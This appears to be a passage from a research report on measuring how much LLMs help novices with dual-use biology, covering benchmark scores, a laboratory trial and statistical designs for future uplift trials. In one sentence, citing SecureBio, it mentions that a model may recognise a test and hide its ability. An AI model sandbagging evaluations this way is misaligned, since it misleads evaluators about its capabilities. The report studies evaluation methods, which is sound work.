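The interval is for an odds ratio, though, and 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio too. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so people with AI were roughly three and a half times as likely to answer correctly. That gain is still large, and much clearer than anything in the planning studies.

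| Average score | Internet only | With LLMs | Experts without LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| DNA fragment coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% | n/a |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | n/a |

On three of the eight sets, each question had several true or false statements, and a correct answer had to identify every true one. This scoring works like an all-steps endpoint. With five statements, guessing would be right about once in 32 tries, or 3%, so the internet-only score of 5.1% in virology was not much better than guessing. The researchers also counted how many changes each answer needed to become correct, and people with AI did better on this finer measure too.

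Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests where the researchers had expert scores, but some of that advantage may have come from extra time. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On the molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2% and the novices 25.3%, so many novices either ignored correct advice or failed to get it. Nobody in either group scored any points on one of the three coding tasks, so that task could not be used to tell whether AI helped.

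In Long-Form Virology, the set most like a complete workflow, people with AI did slightly worse. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* suggests this happened because everyone received the key scientific paper, which left less for the AI to find. Only about 15 people took part in that task, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

### Hundreds of answers from ten people

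Asking each person many questions narrows the interval because luck on individual questions averages out. A person who would get 20% right in the long run could easily score 0 out of 5, but would almost certainly not score 0 out of 100.

But answers from the same person are not independent. Someone who is good at searching will do well on many questions, so the fortieth answer from that person adds less than the first answer from somebody new. The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) measures this. It is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between people. When each arm contains different people and each person answers m questions, the variance of the average score is larger than it would be for independent answers by a factor called the *design effect*:

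design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative. The table shows this for ten people with an ICC of 0.1.

| Questions per person | Total answers | Design effect | Equivalent independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.9 | 53 |
| 40 | 400 | 4.9 | 82 |
| 200 | 2,000 | 20.9 | 96 |

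Ten people cannot provide more information than 100 independent answers, however many questions they answer. Recruiting more people helps more than writing more questions. Ten people answering 40 questions each give 400 answers, which are equivalent to about 82 independent ones. Twenty people answering 20 questions each also give 400 answers, but these are equivalent to about 138 independent ones.

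An analysis that ignores the design effect produces confidence intervals that are too narrow. With 40 questions per person and an ICC of 0.1, the true standard error is about 2.2 times the naive one. If AI had no effect, a two-sided test at the nominal 5% level would then give a significant result more than a third of the time.

The study in which ten people answered the 206 questions had less of this problem, because each person alternated between having AI and not having it. A skilled searcher raised the average in both conditions, so differences in general ability mostly cancelled out, but differences in how much AI helped each person did not. If the true gain averaged 12 percentage points and varied between people with a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error of the average gain would be at least 8/√10, or about 2.5 points, even with unlimited questions.

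Alternating could make the measured uplift too small, because people may learn something from a chatbot on Monday and use it on Tuesday, when they work without the chatbot.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes its overall estimate only as adjusted for variability, so readers can't easily tell how fully the interval allows for the small number of people. The main conclusion hardly depends on this, because an interval twice as wide on a log scale would run from about 1.6 to 10.9 and still exclude the possibility of no effect. The uncertainty does matter to anyone who wants to use the figure of 4.16 itself or apply it to people unlike these participants.

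### Why the laboratory result looks so different

Models of the same generation greatly improved scores on test questions but produced no detectable gain in completing the laboratory workflow. These results are compatible for several reasons.

The simplest explanation is that the laboratory trial was much less precise. Only nine people completed all three core tasks, so a sizeable benefit could have gone undetected.

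People who give better answers with AI may also still have a low chance of completing a whole workflow. Suppose a workflow required three correct decisions, each as hard as a question from the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, and success on each was independent. People with AI would get all three right about 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for people without it. Despite this large relative gain, 93% of the people with AI would still fail, even before accounting for the manual skill the work requires.

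The kind of knowledge probably matters too. On the molecular biology test, novices with AI were wrong about three quarters of the time and scored below the experts. Cloning, which relies on molecular biology, was also the core laboratory task where the AI arm did slightly worse. One match could be a coincidence, but reviewers also found bad advice on cloning in the laboratory transcripts.

Finally, a test question states the problem clearly, while a beginner at the bench first has to work out what the problem is. People in the laboratory trial could also learn from failed attempts and watch videos of the technique. This probably helped the internet-only arm more than extra searching helps with an obscure multiple-choice question.

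### The case for benchmarks

Despite these gaps, SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* argues that test scores are a necessary middle layer of evidence about real risk, stronger than theoretical arguments and weaker than laboratory trials. SecureBio has a stake in this, since its researchers help to build such tests, but the argument is mostly about cost and speed. Developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a well-powered laboratory study costs millions. Researchers can run an existing benchmark on every new model, but they might manage a laboratory trial only once a year.

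SecureBio argues that benchmarks can also rule out a danger if a model scores badly even after testers have tried hard to get good answers from it. Leading models now outscore experts on many tests, so this works mainly for weaker models and harder tests.

SecureBio lists many ways a score can mislead. A model may have seen the answers in training, which makes the score too high. Testers may fail to draw out everything the model can do, or the model may recognise the test and hide its ability, which makes the score too low. A small rise in a score could also correspond to a sudden jump in usefulness, as happened with coding agents, or to no change.

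The most promising part of the proposal is to use laboratory trials to find out which benchmarks predict uplift. Researchers would find the points in participants' transcripts where AI advice helped or misled them, then write test questions about those points. If scores on these questions correlated with uplift in the laboratory, they could provide cheap estimates of uplift for each new model. SecureBio calls such scores "correlates of uplift", after the blood measurements that vaccine researchers use to predict protection from disease.

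Vaccine researchers can check such measurements against many large trials. SecureBio considers only one laboratory uplift study so far, Active Site's trial, sufficiently large. Researchers can use one trial to help choose which questions to ask, but they need several, with models of differing ability, to show that the answers predict laboratory results.

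## Designs that would yield more information

Another laboratory trial that ends with only nine successes would add little. Researchers could learn more from the next one by changing its design, either to answer the same question more precisely or to gain precision by studying an easier question.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues for detailed description instead of formal tests, partly because regulators and designers don't currently face a "go/no-go" decision. But developers do face one when they decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards.

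### More people or more time

Recruiting more people would increase power without changing the research question. The first trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, but METR reports that most of the costs were fixed. If 70% were fixed (an assumption for illustration), each extra participant would cost about $3,700, and a trial with 500 people would cost about $3.2 million, rather than the $6.2 million implied by the average cost per participant. The larger trial would have 80% power to detect a doubling from a baseline success rate of 6.6%.

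That isn't far above the cost of a good benchmark. METR estimates that LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, cost $2.9 million and the Virology Capabilities Test about $0.4 million. The cost gap between trials and benchmarks may therefore be smaller than SecureBio's figures suggest.

Space and staff are harder to scale. Hong and colleagues already ran separate morning and afternoon sessions to fit everyone into the laboratory. A trial three times as large would need more laboratories or successive groups of participants.

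A longer study could also increase power, because more time might raise the success rate in both arms. If extra weeks doubled the baseline from 6.6% to 13.2% and AI still doubled the chance of success, the bell-curve formula gives about 67% power with the original 153 people, instead of 39%. But the internet-only arm might catch up with more time, which would shrink the ratio. The study would also measure what novices can do in, say, sixteen weeks instead of eight. That may be closer to the real threat, since an attacker has no fixed deadline.

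### Choosing the difficulty and the participants

Researchers can also choose tasks that some people complete without AI and others don't. The table shows how many people a study needs for 80% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level if AI doubles the *odds* of success.

| Baseline rate | Success rate in the AI arm | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 404 |
| 20% | 33.3% | 133 |
| 40% | 57.1% | 102 |
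| 70% | 82.4% | 144 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 386 |

A study of a task that almost no one or almost everyone completes needs about four times as many people as a study of a task with a baseline success rate of 40%. Any baseline between about 20% and 70% works well.

The simplest way to reach that range is to make the task easier, for example by supplying a written protocol or removing the irrelevant materials from the inventory. But a protocol replaces some of the help that an AI might give, so a study that supplies one measures whether AI helps people follow instructions and provides little evidence about whether it helps them find or write instructions.

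In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, the latest version of their interview study, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that one practitioner suggested using AI agents as cheap stand-ins for participants in pilots, which could quickly expose badly designed tasks. It wouldn't help much with setting the difficulty of bench work, because a chatbot agent can't make physical errors such as dropping a tube or contaminating a dish.

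Choosing more able participants raises the baseline success rate without changing the task. Suppose a third of novices have a 15% chance of completing every step and the rest have a 2.4% chance, which gives an overall baseline of 6.6%. If a test could pick out the able third, a trial would need about 93 people per arm to detect a doubling, instead of about 250. The researchers would have to test around 560 volunteers to fill both arms, but an hour of testing costs much less than eight weeks in a laboratory.

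The result would then apply only to able novices. According to Paskov and colleagues, researchers already make this kind of trade-off, sometimes choosing curated samples to reduce variation or dropout even though the group is then smaller or less representative. The trade-off seems reasonable for misuse, because the people most likely to finish contribute most of the risk. It would be a mistake only if AI mainly helped the people the test excluded.

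Studies are also more useful if they report uplift separately for different kinds of user, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends. A lone novice may gain mostly information and troubleshooting, while an organised group can pool its skills to act on the same information. Well-resourced groups may gain relatively less because they are already capable, but even a modest improvement for them could have greater consequences.

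### Changing the size of the trial while it runs

Researchers can supplement their planning values with a *blinded review*, in which they count successes partway through the trial without learning which arm the successes came from. If the count is lower than expected, they enlarge the trial by a rule fixed in advance. This barely affects the false-positive rate, because the rule never uses the difference between the arms.

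A blinded review would have caught the planning error in the largest trial. The planning values implied that about 30% of all participants would complete the three core tasks. If the researchers had run the trial in two successive groups of about 76, they would have expected 22 or 23 people in the first group to finish. At the rate they eventually observed, four or five would have finished.

That count alone would have shown the researchers, without revealing who had AI, that they were now searching for a smaller effect. If five of 76 people finish and each arm has 38, the AI arm's success rate can't be above 13%, so the observed gain can't reach the planned 21.6 points. According to the formula, keeping 90% power for the planned risk ratio of 2.15 would have required about 510 people per arm. Few funders would pay for that, but the researchers could at least have given the second group more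 time.

The researchers had no such option in practice, because they randomly assigned all 153 people in one batch. After a review in week five, they could have extended the trial but not added people who would finish alongside the others. Running groups one after another makes a review possible, but the study takes longer and the models change more during it.

#### Stopping after a set number of successes

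Vaccine trials often continue until a planned number of people have caught the disease, however long that takes. An uplift trial could likewise continue until a planned number of people succeed. If the arms are equal in size and success is rare, each success comes from the AI arm with probability

π = RR / (1 + RR)

where RR is the true risk ratio. If AI has no effect, π is one half. If AI doubles the success rate, it is two thirds. The test is then the same as checking whether a coin is biased, and the number of successes needed is about

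D = [0.5z_α + z_β√(π(1 − π))]² / (π − 0.5)²

The trial needs 54 successes to detect a doubling of the success rate and 23 to detect a tripling, with 80% power and a one-sided test at the 5% level. These numbers don't depend on the baseline rate, so the trial keeps its power even if the planners guessed the baseline badly.

If a trial runs until it records 54 successes, overestimating the baseline success rate makes it larger and more expensive instead of reducing its power. If AI doubles a baseline of 10%, about 360 people will produce 54 successes. With a baseline of 6.6%, the trial needs about 545 people if AI doubles the rate, or about 820 if AI has no effect. A real trial would need a maximum size, and it would lose power like any other trial if it reached that maximum before recording 54 successes.

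This design also confounds speed with success. If the trial stops when the 54th person finishes and the AI only makes people faster, the AI arm will have more finishers on that day, even if the other arm would have caught up a month later.

#### Looking at the results early

Some trials compare the arms before the end and stop if the answer is already clear. Each extra comparison raises the false-positive rate, to about 8% if researchers test at the 5% level halfway through and again at the end. *Group-sequential* designs keep the rate at 5% by using a stricter threshold for each test. One common choice sets the thresholds at about 0.9% halfway through and 4.7% at the end, and it adds only a percent or two to the maximum sample size.

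Interim analyses can catch very large effects early, and a fivefold uplift would be worth knowing about months sooner. They help much less with a doubling, because a trial with four or five successes at halfway can't reach a significance threshold of 0.9%, however those successes are split between the arms.

Medical trials also stop early when a treatment looks unlikely to work, but an uplift trial probably shouldn't. Its most useful result may be a low upper limit on the benefit of AI, and stopping early leaves the confidence interval wide, which raises that limit.

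### Several models and one comparison group

Three separate two-arm trials with 100 people per arm would need 600 people. A single trial with three AI arms and a shared internet-only arm needs 400 people for the same precision in each comparison. Because the shared arm contributes to all three comparisons, making it √3 times as large as each AI arm (137 people against 79) reduces the total to about 374.

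The AI arms could use different models, the same model with and without safeguards, or the same model with more training for its users. METR describes adding another model as straightforward once researchers have recruited the participants. Sharing one control arm requires fewer people than running several trials, but splitting the original 153 participants into four arms would have left about 38 in each and weakened every comparison. And if the people in the control arm happen to be less skilled than the other participants, all the models will look more helpful than they are.

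Models change faster than trials can be completed. Paskov and colleagues note that rigorous studies of long tasks can take months or years, and the research question may have changed by the time they end.

In METR's account, Luca Righetti, a senior author of the largest trial, proposes that researchers run a trial about twice a year and use the results to check the benchmarks that developers run on each model in between. He adds that this suits only releases that a developer can partly reverse, for example by tightening the safeguards on a model it hosts. If the developer has published the model's weights, a worrying result six months later comes too late to reverse the release.

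Repeated trials could also solve the problem of small numbers. Four trials the size of the first, with the same tasks and endpoint, would together have about 86% power to detect an average doubling of the success rate. The average would cover several generations of models, so it would give little information about any one of them. A rising trend across the four trials would still be a useful warning, but detecting it would require keeping the tasks the same. Practitioners in the interviews proposed shared libraries of tasks partly for this reason.

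Righetti suggests a continuous trial for periods when policymakers need constant evidence, with new participants joining as new models appear. The trial has to compare people who join at about the same time. Suppose better online videos raise the baseline from 6% to 10% over a year, and AI has no effect. Comparing next year's AI users with this year's internet-only arm would show a false gain of four percentage points. People also become more used to AI tools, and one practitioner warned that even six months could change how the same group performs.

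#### When the model changes during the trial

Developers can change a model without announcing it. One practitioner working on a cybersecurity study noticed that the same model had begun to refuse many more requests, and the team could no longer use the earlier version. If some participants in the AI arm get the old version and others get the new one, they don't all receive the same treatment.

A model change distorts a trial's comparison less if it reaches all participants in the AI arm at once. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the whole AI arm got GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. The comparison between the arms remained fair, but it measured the effect of access to a changing set of models, so nobody can isolate GPT-5's contribution.

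Practitioners would like developers to guarantee a fixed version of the model for the length of a study. This makes the result easier to interpret, though the model may be out of date when the study ends. A fixed version seems better for a decision about one release, but letting the models change is more realistic for estimating what beginners can do with whatever is on the market.

### Measuring skill before the draw

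Researchers can account for some of the variation between participants by measuring their skill at the start. One candidate measure is the nonverbal reasoning test that predicted success in cell culture (odds ratio 1.91 per standard deviation). An analysis that includes this score compares people of similar ability, so less of the difference between the arms is due to chance.

A rough formula for the share of the variation that such a score explains is

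R² ≈ (ln OR)² × p(1 − p)

where OR is the odds ratio per standard deviation and p is the overall success rate. The number of people that a study needs falls by about the same share. For cell culture, where 62% succeeded, the saving is about 10%, which is like recruiting 15 extra people. For the full sequence, even if the score predicted success equally well, the saving would be only about 2%. When success is this rare, most able people fail too, so knowing who is able explains little of the result.

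Participants also need to take the test before they are randomly assigned to an arm, because their assignment could affect whether they stay or how hard they try. This trial gave the test at the end. The 127 people who took it averaged 115.5 in the internet-only arm and 114.4 in the AI arm, on a scale with a standard deviation of 15, so a difference in reasoning ability between the arms probably doesn't explain the null result.

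Practitioners also suggest balancing the arms on prior experience when assigning people. In this trial, that would have made almost no difference. In cell culture, the odds ratio per standard deviation was 1.02 for biology experience and 1.05 for experience with LLMs. The participants were all novices, so their experience varied little. A short practical test at the bench might predict success better than either measure, but this would need to be tested.

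Adjusting for skill is cheap and doesn't change the task. It's worth doing for the single tasks, but it won't rescue an all-steps endpoint.

### Giving everyone a chance at every step

Researchers can gain still more information by supplying the inputs for each step, so that a person who fails one step can attempt the next. They can then estimate each step's success rate from everyone in the arm and multiply the rates.

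The precision of the product follows from its logarithm, which turns multiplication into addition:

ln(p̂₁p̂₂p̂₃) = ln p̂₁ + ln p̂₂ + ln p̂₃

The variance of an observed rate p̂ is p(1 − p)/n. For small errors, an error in p̂ changes ln p̂ by about the error divided by p, so the variance of ln p̂ is the variance of p̂ divided by p²:

Var(ln p̂) ≈ [p(1 − p)/n] / p² = (1 − p)/(np)

If the errors at different steps are independent, their variances add, so the variance of the log of the product is

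Σ (1 − pⱼ)/(npⱼ)

Suppose a task has three steps with success rates of 50%, 40% and 30%, which multiply to 6%, and 150 people attempt every step. If we estimate overall success by multiplying the observed step rates, the log of the estimate has a variance of about (1 + 1.5 + 2.33)/150, or 0.032, and a standard error of 0.18. If we instead count the people who complete all three steps, the variance on the log scale is about 0.94/(150 × 0.06), or 0.104, and the standard error is 0.32. The 95% interval around 6% is then about 4.2% to 8.5% for the product and 3.2% to 11.3% for the direct count. Direct counting would need about 490 people to match the product's precision.

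If AI doubled the overall success rate by raising each step's rate by about a quarter, a study with 150 people in each arm would have about 91% power using the product of the step rates and about 55% using a direct count of overall successes.

The gain comes entirely from supplying the inputs. In an ordinary trial, 75 of the 150 people would pass the first step, 30 of those would pass the second, and nine of those the third. Multiplying 75/150 by 30/75 by 9/30 gives 9/150, the same as the direct count, with the same uncertainty.

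The largest trial gave participants the DNA for virus production, so they could attempt virus production even if they had failed at cloning. But they had to succeed at cell culture first, which kept out 58 of the 153. Supplying healthy cells to everyone would have let all of them attempt it.

#### Why the product can be wrong

The product of the step rates underestimates the overall success rate if the same people tend to pass every step. For example, if half the participants have step rates of 75%, 65% and 50% and the rest have rates of 25%, 15% and 10%, the product of the average rates is still 6%, but 12.4% of people would pass all three steps. The interval around the product, roughly 4% to 9% after allowing for the overlap, would usually miss the true rate. A larger trial would make this more misleading because the interval would narrow around the same wrong value.

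Comparing the arms cancels the error in some cases but not others. If AI multiplies every person's chance at every step by 1.2, the product and the true rate both rise by a factor of 1.73. If AI instead produces the same average step rates by helping only the weaker half, whose rates rise to 45%, 31% and 22%, the ratio of the products is still 1.73, but the true ratio is 1.11, because most of the people AI helped still fail at least one step. A chatbot could plausibly help weaker beginners the most, so most of a large uplift in the product could be spurious.

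Researchers who test AI agents face the same problem when an agent almost never completes a whole task. They can start the agent from a prepared state at each milestone, run it a few times from there, and combine the results. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Højmark and colleagues, which found that estimates built from milestones can understate how often agents complete the whole task.

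*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, a mathematical analysis, includes an extreme case in which multiplying milestone success rates understates overall success. Suppose a hidden factor makes every attempt succeed in 10% of runs and every attempt fail in the rest. Two milestones then each have a 10% success rate, and the product is 1%, but the agent completes both in 10% of runs. Milestones can also understate success if another route avoids them.

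Prepared states can bias the estimate upwards too. A beginner who receives pure DNA and healthy cells from the staff has an easier job than one who has to use their own. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that tests from prepared states can't show whether the results carry over to states that the agent reaches by itself. In the laboratory, researchers could check this by randomly assigning people who passed a step to continue with either their own product or the staff's version.

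Failures at each step are also hard to translate into the risk from someone who keeps trying. Suppose an agent fails ten times out of ten at each of four milestones. If every failure sends it back to the start, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that this record can support, with 97.5% confidence, the claim that the chance of finishing within 169 attempts is at most 1%. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record supports that claim for only ten attempts. Laboratory work is often closer to the second case. For example, a failed cloning attempt doesn't destroy the cells stored in the freezer.

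A trial could avoid choosing between the two methods by supplying inputs late. Participants would work with their own materials until a fixed date for each step, and anyone still stuck would then receive what they needed for the next one. People who completed every step without that help would count towards the all-steps endpoint, while everyone would contribute to the success rate for each step. Each step would need enough time for a fair attempt, so the trial would probably have to run longer than eight weeks.
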